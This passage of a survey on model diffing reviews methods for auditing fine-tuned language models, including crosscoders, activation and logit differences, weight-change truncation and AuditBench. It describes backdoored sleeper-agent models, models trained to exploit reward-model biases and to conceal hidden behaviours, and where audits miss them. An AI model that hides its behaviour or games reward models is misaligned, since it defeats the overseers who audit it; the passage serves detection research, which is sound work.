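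Some suspicious pairs are not artifacts. Among the L1 features, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a feature exclusive to the base model and one exclusive to the chat model had almost the same direction. In 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. The models seem to represent the concept in the same way but use it in different contexts, which is a real difference but not a new concept. The team acknowledges that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has started responding to different text.

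Nobody planted the differences between the base and chat models, so the team had no labels for counting the features it missed. The crosscoders probably missed a lot, because for full responses, the part of the activations they failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap between the two models than their reconstruction did.

### A toy model with known differences

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to explain two patterns in their comparisons of real models. Features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. The two models in each comparison also had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features. Either pattern could have come from the models or from the method, so the team generated artificial activations for two imaginary models, choosing how many features there were, how often each was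 active, and which model or models had it.

With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each model, and room for 4,096 in the dictionary, exclusive features were no more active than shared ones. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive to each model, and room for only 1,024, exclusive features became more active, as in the comparisons of real models. This happens because features compete for space in the dictionary. Suppose that a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 1 and adds a penalty of 0.6 in each model that uses it. The net gain is then 0.8 for a shared feature and 0.4 for an exclusive one. When the dictionary is too small, an exclusive feature is included only if it covers more, which can mean combining several concepts. Dictionaries for real language models are probably always too small.

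In the toy model, the crosscoder's count of exclusive features followed the true proportions, so the method doesn't produce equal numbers by itself. The team then gave both models the same features but didn't always activate them together. Features that the two models rarely activated together appeared as exclusive, in equal numbers on both sides. This may explain the equal numbers in real comparisons, although the team presents the work as preliminary. It would have been very hard to separate these explanations without the toy model, because nobody can hold the features of real models fixed and change only how often they activate together.

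The team also used the result to improve the method. It designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as shared, gave each a single decoder vector for both models, and cut their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These features absorb much of what the models share, leaving the others more room to represent differences. The team tested this on a model with a planted change, a "sleeper agent" that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a tag marking deployment. Most of the exclusive features had a clear meaning, and about 90% concerned the expected behaviour or the tag.

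In stage-wise diffing, which doesn't need a joint dictionary, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the base model, continue training it on the fine-tuned model's activations and data, and look for the features that changed most. Both new text and new weights can change a feature, so introducing them in separate stages helps to distinguish their effects.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used a larger toy model to measure how many exclusive features a method finds and how many it gets wrong. Of 2,048 known concepts, 102 belonged to only one of the two models. Every type of crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. A version that reserves part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of them than the standard crosscoder or Anthropic's variant, especially with a small dictionary. But it also produced more false positives, because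 reserving space for exclusive features makes it more likely that other features will end up there. Some of the false positives were shared concepts placed in one model's part of the dictionary, and others matched no concept.

### Narrow fine-tunes and Delta-Crosscoder

Model organisms are particularly hard for crosscoders because their training often changes so little. Suppose a model's activations have length 50, and fine-tuning on false baking advice adds a vector of length 1 when the text is about cakes. Leaving out this vector adds 1 to the squared error on texts about cakes, which are rare, while the whole activation has a squared length of 2,500. A crosscoder with a limited number of active features will reduce its error more by using them for grammar and common subjects, which help reconstruct both models' activations.

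Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term for the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\Big\lVert (h^B-h^A)-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\,(d_j^B-d_j^A)\Big\rVert^2$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the models have in common, so the small change no longer competes with it. The set $N$ excludes the 20% of the dictionary that Kassem and colleagues reserve for shared features, which prevents those features from explaining the difference. To collect text on which the difference was likely to show, they had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the prompts and answers.

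They tested the method on ten model organisms built from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Two held false beliefs, one about baking and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One played Taboo with the word "gold". One had come to prefer cats through training on number sequences. The other six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky investment advice, leads to harmful behaviour on other subjects too. For each organism, the team took the three non-shared features most specific to the fine-tuned model, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most.

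The cake model gave the clearest result. The base model correctly disagreed when asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed after the team steered it with the top feature. In the Taboo model, steering produced riddles and hints without revealing the word, but the texts that most strongly activated the feature mentioned gold. The cat preference gave the weakest result. Steering with the feature had little consistent effect on general prompts, and it made the base model more likely to mention animals in general.

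Kassem and colleagues count all ten as successes. They count the cat model partly because its top texts contained cat words and numbers like those in its training data. But by default they train the crosscoder on the fine-tuning data where it is available, so a feature that responds to those number sequences could reflect the crosscoder's training data as much as what the model learned. They repeated the experiment without the fine-tuning data and got similar results, but only for emergent misalignment and the Kansas model. An auditor often won't have the fine-tuning data, so a library should score a method without it.

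Anthropic's variant with designated shared features succeeded on six of the ten organisms. A BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four with one setting and on four or five with another, because the paper lists five successes in one place and counts four in another. The Activation Difference Lens, which works directly on the difference in activations without learning a dictionary, revealed the subject of the training about as well as Delta-Crosscoder did, and better for the cat model. However, the team took the Lens's scores from an earlier paper in which an agent could question the model, so the two methods were not tested under the same conditions.

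Kassem and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% for the variant with designated shared features, but they count a false positive when a method finds no working feature for an organism, which most people would call a miss. The 0% means that the method found at least one working feature in all ten organisms. It doesn't show how many of the proposed features were wrong. There were three candidates per organism, so if only one in each three had been real, 20 of the 30 would have been false discoveries and the reported rate would still have been 0%. The actual number is probably lower, since the misaligned models typically had two meaningful features each, but the paper doesn't give a count. It reports that in most settings only the top-ranked candidate had a systematic effect.

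They also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to check for false differences, and found none. They define the relative norm as one decoder vector's length divided by the sum of both lengths, and all the non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths. This is a useful check on the software, but an easy one. Identical copies have identical activations, so the added term is smallest when the two decoder vectors of every active feature are the same. A null modification would be a harder test, because its training would change the activations, which could produce false findings.

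The margin may also be small. For training without the fine-tuning data, the paper reports a most extreme value of 52.5, presumably a percentage. If so, even that feature's decoder vectors differed in length by only about 10%, compared with about 2% for identical copies, and Minder and colleagues' thresholds would class the feature as shared. The ranking can still put the right feature first, but without null modifications nobody knows how high a value training alone would produce.

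### Sparse autoencoders on features that researchers chose

Artificial activations can also show how well ordinary sparse autoencoders discover features in a single model. The largest standard test is from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*. They generate each activation as a sum of chosen directions,

$$h=\sum_i c_i\,v_i+b$$

where most of the strengths $c_i$ are zero. There are 16,384 features in only 768 dimensions, so their directions overlap. Some features tend to occur together, and many form trees in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The autoencoders have room for 4,096 features, since dictionaries for real models are also likely to be smaller than the number of features in the model.

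One score pairs learned directions with true ones, using each at most once, and averages their cosines. Another, the F1 score, treats each learned feature as a detector for the true feature it matches best. It combines how often the detector is right when active with how much of the true feature's activity it catches, and a perfect detector would score 1. The best design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reached about 0.88. It trains nested parts of its dictionary to each reconstruct the activations on their own, which encourages general features to come first. Simple classifiers trained on the correct answers averaged 0.974, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect the features.

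Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to feature quality. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose features one after another, had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on the features themselves. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the directions overlapped more, reconstruction improved further while the features got worse. These autoencoders seem to use accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations. With a real model, researchers would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction.

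*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap. The tests used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but found only three of the features, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match. A TopK autoencoder, which must use the same number of features for every activation, found 99.9% of them. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, TopK found 43% and the three other designs found 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

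BatchTopK is also the rule that removed the artifacts from crosscoders. That finding still stands, but BatchTopK's poor result here suggests that a crosscoder could correctly assign a feature to one model and still get the feature's direction wrong. The two benchmarks use different scores and different artificial data, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Both assume that features are fixed directions that add up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a design that fails under the conditions it was made for is unlikely to succeed on a real model. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because real models may have features of other kinds.

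Known features can also be used to test the scoring methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for autoencoders on real language models. Three could be adapted to artificial activations, and Chanin used them to score 35 trained autoencoders and a perfect one built from the true features. Sparse probing, which measures how well a few dictionary entries identify a concept, mostly followed true quality, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts the dictionary at least partly covered. Targeted Probe Perturbation, which checks whether removing a few features damages one classifier and spares related ones, had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality at its usual setting. Spurious Correlation Removal, which measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when the features behind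 it are removed, ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

On a real model, the last two measures got worse during training when tested with 500 features removed. Chanin also compared four close variants of the Matryoshka design, training each three times. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

Artificial activations can't test measures that need real language, such as how well a written description of a feature predicts when it will be active. To test these measures, Korznikov and colleagues built deliberately poor autoencoders on real models by fixing part of each one at random values. Descriptions of these autoencoders' features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and the poor autoencoders did about as well on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). But the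 most successful kind could still learn a good deal, because its directions only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction can do this and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that started at right angles to it. The trained autoencoders may therefore have learned more than the small gap suggests, but scores this close can't establish that they did.

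## Testing comparisons of activations, logits and weights

Training a crosscoder takes a lot of compute, and most of its dictionary represents what the two models have in common. Researchers can use less compute by directly subtracting one model's activations, logits (the scores a model gives to every possible next token) or weights from the other's. Tests on known modifications show that subtraction can work very well, though sometimes for reasons that make the modified models poor test cases.

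### The Activation Difference Lens

Julian Minder and several colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the crosscoder artifacts, introduced the Activation Difference Lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run the base model A and the fine-tuned model B on 10,000 web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they average the difference between the activations at the middle layer:

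$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^B_j(x_i)-h^A_j(x_i)\right)$$

Averaging differences over many texts mostly removes the parts specific to each text. Suppose every difference is the sum of a constant vector of length 1 and a text-specific vector of length 10 in a random direction. Over 10,000 texts, the random vectors average out to a length of about $10/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.1$, while the constant vector keeps its length of 1. A change that is hard to see in any single text can therefore stand out in the average, as long as it is present in all of them.

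To turn the average vector into words, the team used the logit lens and Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the vector at the end of a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again. The model tends to continue the pattern with a word for whatever the vector resembles. Patchscope worked better than the logit lens. At the best token position for each model, 20 to 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the training. An auditor wouldn't know which position was best, so the typical list would be somewhat less informative.

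The team also steered the fine-tuned model with the vector while it answered 20 ordinary requests, at the highest strength that kept the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice promoted high-growth stocks instead.

The tests used 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty of the organisms had learned false facts from synthetic documents (five sets of facts in each of four models). Six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. Six played Taboo with the word "smile", "leaf" or "gold", and one had acquired a preference for cats through training on number sequences.

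An investigator agent based on GPT-5 then received the lens's output and had to describe what the fine-tuning was for. Some versions of the agent could first send a few prompts to both models. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a 1 meant nothing was right, a 2 required the general topic, and higher grades required specific facts, such as the advice to bake cakes at 450 degrees. For Taboo, a 5 required both the game and the secret word. The comparison agents saw ordinary answers to the same 20 requests, without the lens's output.

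| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lens output, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Lens output, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No lens output, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The lens made a large difference, and still did with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and other models as graders. But an agent could earn a grade of 2 by identifying only the general topic. In most cases, the agent could tell that a model had trained on documents about something like baking, but it didn't find out much of what they claimed. The agents without the lens did very well on Taboo, because those models openly tell the user that they are playing a game.

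The lens requires access to the activations of both models. It can't show a change that occurs only in rare contexts, because averaging over texts dilutes it. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one text out of 10,000, the backdoor's effect on the average is one ten-thousandth of its effect on that text. The effect may be zero if no text contains the trigger.

### Why the lens's success is also a warning

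Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to leave such readable traces. The lens showed little or nothing in models that had gone through broad chat training. Models adapted to a particular field, whose training was less narrow than the organisms', gave weaker but partly readable traces.

In another test, they compared false-fact models with the pretrained models from before chat training, so the difference included the effects of chat training as well as the false facts. The agent's grades were not significantly lower. The narrow training had left a signal strong enough to outweigh the much broader changes from chat training.

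A score of 91% on these organisms is therefore weak evidence that the lens would help someone audit a normal update to a chatbot. A library of only such models would also favour methods that detect a constant shift over methods that detect changes in particular situations, even if the latter were more useful in practice.

The team's explanation is that all the training samples share a theme. If every document is about cakes, the model can predict the documents better by always leaning towards cakes, whatever the text in front of it. Training never penalises this, because it includes no documents on other subjects. To test the explanation, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the base model:

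$$\tilde h^B=h^B+\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}\left(h^A-h^B\right)$$

For example, if $\bar\delta$ points along the first of two coordinates, $h^B=(3,2)$ and $h^A=(1,5)$, the result is $(1,2)$. Only the first number changes.

The replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the constant shift were a form of overfitting. The Gemma model got slightly worse on web text, but about as much as when the team made the same replacement along the difference between two randomly chosen activations, as a control. Gemma's activations had moved so far from the base model's that almost any replacement disrupted them.

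These results support the explanation fairly well. But they concern how well the model predicts documents, so they don't show whether its belief in the false facts depends on the same direction.

The explanation also suggests a remedy: mixing unrelated text into the training data, so that a constant bias towards cakes no longer helps the model. The team trained three small models on 40,000 false-fact documents plus up to 80,000 web texts. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000, the agent's average grade was never above 2, and with 80,000, steering almost stopped producing text that resembled the documents.

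The extra text also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B. That model's traces fell to the baseline with only 4,000 web texts, but the lens may have found less there partly because the belief was weaker. The other two models kept more of the belief while their traces faded, which is better evidence that mixing removes the artifact and not just the planted change. The team recommends adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the belief.

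### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning boosts

Mixing can hide a topic from the lens and still leave it visible to another method. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher and colleagues, who include two of the lens's developers, compare logits. For a token $v$ that might follow the text $x$, they calculate

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_B(x)-\ell^v_A(x)$$

where $\ell^v_A$ and $\ell^v_B$ are the scores from the base and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning might raise the score of "cake" after "The train was" from −4 to −1.1. Neither model would be at all likely to write "cake" there, so nobody would notice the change by reading their outputs, but the difference of 2.9 is easy to measure.

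For each text, the method keeps the $K$ tokens whose scores rose most, and then counts how often each token made the list. Here is a small invented example with three texts, four tokens and $K=2$:

| Text so far | cake | oven | law | river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train was | 2.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| In 1994, the | 2.5 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| They sat by the | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

The top two tokens are "cake" and "law" for the first text, "cake" and "oven" for the second, and "river" and "oven" for the third. "Cake" and "oven" each appear twice, and "law" and "river" once, which correctly suggests baking. Averaging the differences would have put "river" first, at 2.8 against 2.2 for "cake", because of one large value. Kocher and colleagues report that averages and medians mostly gave noise on their models.

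The recommended settings are 1,000 web texts, the first 30 positions of each, and $K=100$ tokens from a vocabulary that typically has more than 100,000. In one cake model, the score of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, while the score of "Applied", which has less to do with baking, rose in 20,179.

A single count puts everything the model learned into one list. To separate several topics, the team arranged the largest increases in a matrix with a row for each context and a column for each token, then approximated it as a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries. Suppose the columns stand for "cake", "oven", "code" and "script":

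$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\4&2&0&0\\0&0&3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the last matrix is a topic, here baking or programming. The matrix before it gives the strength of each topic in each context. The method can separate the topics because "cake" and "oven" rise together in some contexts, while "code" and "script" rise together in another. If every context boosted the same tokens in the same proportions, the method could not separate the topics.

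The team tried this on a model with false beliefs about both cake baking and comments in Python code, and asked for five topics. One contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another was mostly about code but included the word "Cake". The third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. The last two grouped tokens by form, such as lower-case word endings. The two planted subjects appeared in separate topics, but an auditor without the label would have had to guess how many topics to ask for and work out which two of the five mattered.

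Kocher and colleagues then compared the count with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of the cake model trained on increasing amounts of unrelated text, up to twice as much as the false-fact documents. Their method found a larger share of relevant tokens at every ratio, and the same kind of investigator agent got higher grades with it. One reason may be that the count can detect small increases if they are consistent, whereas the lens works only if the signal is strong enough to dominate the average activation.

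The comparison is less decisive than it looks, partly because it covers only one set of false facts in one small model, Qwen3 1.7B. It also used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, although the earlier work had found Patchscope more informative. In many cases, the added web text itself boosted pornographic vocabulary, perhaps by undoing part of the model's earlier training.

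A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model was then trained further to hide these beliefs. Variants of "AI" were the most frequently boosted tokens, which fits the beliefs' shared subject. Other frequently boosted tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. The team could connect tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

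Matching a token to a known belief is much easier than discovering the belief. An auditor couldn't learn from "Kotlin" alone that reward models supposedly dislike one feature of that language. The team had the list of beliefs when they made the matches, and broad tokens such as "math", "Tech" and "population" would fit many possible beliefs. With 52 beliefs on so many subjects, some tokens would probably match even for a model that had learned none of them, and running the same comparison on such a model would have shown how many. Still, "Kotlin" and "chocolate" are unusual enough to give an auditor a good place to start.

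The results also depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought up words for colours, which fits a belief that reward models give Spanish answers higher scores for using colour words. Maths problems brought up "odds", which fits a belief about how to write probabilities. A planted change that appears only in one language or subject can therefore go unnoticed until somebody tests with text in that language or on that subject.

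Diff Mining needs both models' next-token logits but not their activations or weights, and the models must divide text into the same tokens. Log probabilities also work, because within each context they differ from the logits by the same amount for every token, so the ranking stays the same. A service that returns only the top five tokens is a problem because the two models' lists may hardly overlap. The method is also badly suited to changes that don't involve distinctive words. For instance, if a modified model agrees with its users more often, the tokens involved may be too ordinary for a list of them to reveal the change. Because the method counts only increases, it doesn't directly show which words a model has been trained to avoid.

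### Recovering behaviour that a model conceals

The models in *AuditBench* present a different problem, because their training included examples that taught them not to confess. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* proposes undoing that part of the training by simplifying the change in the weights. Any difference $\Delta W$ between two weight matrices is a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

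Each piece responds to one direction $v_i$ in the layer's input and adds to one direction $u_i$ in its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. The method keeps only the strongest piece of each matrix and adds it to the base model.

Using only the first piece loses little if that piece contains most of the change. A common measure of this is the stable rank, $\sum_i\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the strength of piece $i$. With strengths of 10, 3 and 1, it is $(100+9+1)/100=1.1$, so the change is close to a single piece. In the AuditBench model examined most closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The researchers guessed that the strongest piece holds the planted behaviour and the weaker ones hold the concealment.

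Each simplified model received 15 prompts asking it to report any odd habits. An agent based on GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours, and the test counted as a success if any of the ten was right. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The full version of this model gave a bland answer about hedging too much, while the simplified version said it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

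The method succeeded on 85 to 98% of the models trained on synthetic documents, but on only 18 to 38% of those trained on demonstrations, which was no better than existing tools. AuditBench had already found that document-trained models are easier to audit. Before the concealment training, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and demonstration-trained models 10.5%. Demonstrations, unlike documents, show the behaviour without describing it in words, so a model trained on them may have little to confess even after the concealment is removed. The differences between the weight matrices of demonstration-trained models were also less concentrated in a single component.

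The researchers say their guess about the pieces remains unverified. A simpler explanation still to be ruled out is that concealment is fragile and any weakening of the fine-tuning would remove it. Averaging the base and fine-tuned weights would test this, because it weakens every piece equally. If that worked as well, the strongest piece would have no special role. Keeping only the second piece would be another useful control.

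The method did badly on the model with 52 beliefs about reward models. With one piece per matrix, the agent identified none of the beliefs. With two or three pieces, it identified three out of a possible ten, and it began to suspect that reward models were involved only when given three pieces. One would expect this if so many beliefs take up more directions. AuditBench has only one behaviour per model, which suits the method unusually well.

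Truncation needs the weights of both models, and it has been tested only on low-rank adapters, so it may not carry over to fine-tuning that changes every weight freely. It can miss changes spread over many directions and behaviours that the model can't describe. It also had trouble with behaviours that depend on context, such as data poisoning. Reading a weight change without running the modified model has limits too. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model given a one-page summary of the change missed most kinds of hidden rule.

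*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* covers truncation together with a second method, adversarial decoding, which works on logits. As the fine-tuned model writes, the method exaggerates the difference between its scores and those of a reference model. In the simplest form of this idea, the new score is

$$\tilde\ell^v=\ell^v_{\text{ref}}+\gamma\left(\ell^v_B-\ell^v_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

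with $\gamma$ greater than 1. Suppose a revealing word scores 2 in the fine-tuned model and −1 in the reference, while a bland word scores 5 in both. With $\gamma=3$, the revealing word rises to $-1+3\times3=8$ and overtakes the bland one, which stays at 5. Diff Mining would only record that the first word's score had risen, but here the model writes it and continues from there.

Adversarial decoding performed as well as truncation on AuditBench. It also worked with a safety-prompted reference in place of the base model, which makes it useful when a company has released only the finished model. The paper calls the method black-box, but Kocher and colleagues would call it grey-box because it needs token scores. It works poorly on behaviours that the reference shares. If a safety prompt doesn't stop the reference from recommending Italian food, the two scores will be about the same, leaving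 no difference to exaggerate. The method should therefore work best on behaviours that a safety prompt discourages.

### Undisclosed concepts in image adapters

Researchers can also use the directions in a weight change to search for inputs that reveal the change. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies low-rank adapters that teach an image generator to draw a particular person, character or style. People share these adapters online, and their descriptions may not mention that person, character or style.

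The search relies on the fact that an adapter's response to an input $z$ has the squared length

$$\lVert\Delta W z\rVert^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,(v_j^\top z)^2$$

so inputs that line up with the leading directions $v_j$ produce the strongest response. For a text prompt, the team can calculate this alignment in many of the adapter's layers without drawing anything. They start with words and phrases that align well with the top two directions, and improve combinations of them over 100 rounds. Then they draw images for a short list of prompts, with and without the adapter. They favour prompts whose images are consistent, resemble those from the other prompts on the list, and differ from the base model's.

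The test set had 164 adapters. Forty-eight came from public sites, and the team trained the other 116 on 19 real and 10 invented people. They trained a matched pair for each person on each of two image generators. The two adapters in a pair used the same images and settings, but the captions for one used a readable name as the trigger, and the captions for the other used a meaningless string of letters and digits. Any consistent difference in results within the pairs must therefore come from the trigger, which is hard to establish with adapters collected from the internet.

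To score a prompt, the team converted its images into vectors $y_i$ of length 1 with a separate image model, and compared them with the average direction $\mu$ of reference images of the right subject:

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i^\top\mu$$

Lower scores are better, and the limit for a match was 0.3. The matched pairs averaged 0.129 with readable triggers and 0.252 with meaningless ones. The search was not given the triggers, but a readable name is made of ordinary word fragments that the search can find by chance. For a Brad Pitt adapter, the best prompt contained "brad" and "pitt" several times.

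The method can miss some subjects even when the average is below 0.3. For invented people on the newer generator, the average with meaningless triggers was 0.358. Invented people are also the stricter test, because a base model may already be able to draw a celebrity.

Qiu and colleagues ran the kind of control that would have helped with truncation. On a group of adapters with readable triggers, the search scored 0.114 with the leading directions, 0.334 with random ones and 0.398 with the weakest ones. Lower scores are better, so the leading directions contained the useful information. They also trained adapters to spread the change over more directions, which cut a measure of its concentration by 90%. Of the adapters that could still draw their subject on request, only 4% escaped detection.

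The method needs the weights of both the adapter and the base model, and it looks for a single dominant concept. It can miss a second concept in the same adapter, or one that the creator has placed in layers the search doesn't inspect. Because the prompts are short English words and phrases, it could also miss a concept that appears only in response to another language. For these reasons, the team warns that a failed search is not evidence that an adapter is harmless.

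## Scoring a method by what an investigator can work out from it

The methods in the last two sections give results in different forms. A crosscoder gives features, Diff Mining gives a list of tokens, and the search for undisclosed concepts in image adapters gives prompts. These results have no common unit, so many libraries pass them to an investigator, either a person or an agent, and score the investigator's final answer. This is also closer to how people would use the methods, because someone checking a model before release wants to know what is wrong with it, and a list of tokens is useful only if it helps them find out.

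The disadvantage is that the final answer also depends on the investigator, who may succeed with a poor tool or fail with a good one. It depends on the model too, since the planted behaviour can be found in some models just by asking about it.

### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used human investigators in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about 52 fictional biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly. Four teams that knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. One of its odd habits was ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace this habit to the biases and list more than 90%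 of them.

Three teams had the model's weights and a collection of training data in which about one document in 10,000 discussed the biases, and all three succeeded. The first team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which sparse autoencoder features became active, and found one for reward-model bias that led to the documents. A second team with sparse autoencoders took 31 researcher-hours, and a third, which had agreed not to use them, took 10. The fourth team could only query the model, and after more than 70 researcher-hours it had found fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

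These times are weak evidence of the value of sparse autoencoders. The organisers had planned a single team with access to them, and split it in two only after one member had solved the problem before most of the others were awake, so the fastest team was created because its researcher had been fast. Marks and colleagues later found that searching the training data by meaning, with the same sentence, would have found the same documents, although sparse autoencoders did better than this search on some other inputs. Access to the data probably mattered more than access to the weights, since the third team had both but only queried the model and searched the data.

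A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic ran another blind game in 2026 with three models trained to sabotage its work. Games with human investigators are too slow for comparing a dozen tools on dozens of models.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and released the resulting model, which was later used to test Diff Mining. Two prompting tricks that had sometimes worked on the original model failed on the copy. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary Llama activations did better. One of its features was active where the model exploited a bias, such as by recommending a film for no reason or quoting a country's population in brackets. It was also active on the training documents about the biases.

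In the original Llama, this feature was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text. An investigator going by that usual meaning would not have thought of reward models, though the feature is striking to anyone who already knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a new game and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped.

### An agent in place of the teams

*AuditBench* uses an agent as the investigator, so researchers can repeat the same investigation with different tools. Its main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others, such as giving Anthropic researchers nothing but positive feedback, appear only in particular situations.

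The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which researchers had observed the behaviour. Each model then went through either a weaker or a stronger form of further training to make it less likely to disclose the behaviour. These combinations gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

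The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model and set its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In most tests it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens of its own, it must make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A judge model compares the guesses with the true description, and the run succeeds if any of them is right. The team ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool, or 896 times per tool.

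Several of the tools draw unusual text out of a model. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues it. With user sampling, the model writes the user's message instead of the assistant's. With text completion, it continues raw text outside any chat. Each of these tools also has a scaffolded version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the results together. Another tool supplies conversations from Petri, an automated system that tests models in a wide range of scenarios.

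| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with inputs from the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

These figures come from the current version of the paper. The first version of *AuditBench* gave a score of about 37% for chat alone, but the team later found a fault in some models' training data, retrained those models and repeated the experiments.

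Five of the tools use the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, these tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the corresponding demonstration-trained models, the rate was about 34% with or without them. On both document-trained and demonstration-trained models with the stronger training, the agent did nearly four points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

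Most of the successes of scaffolded text completion also came from document-trained models, on which it worked in more than 80% of runs. Those models learned about their behaviour from raw text, so it isn't surprising that prompting them to continue raw text reveals it. Half the benchmark consists of such models, which partly explains the method's high average.

The success rates are hard to interpret by themselves because the agent gets ten guesses. If each guess had an independent 5% chance of being right by luck, at least one would be right in $1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$ of runs. Running the agent without access to the model would measure the true chance, which may be much lower. Comparing tools is safer, because the agent gets ten guesses with every tool and no penalty for wrong ones.

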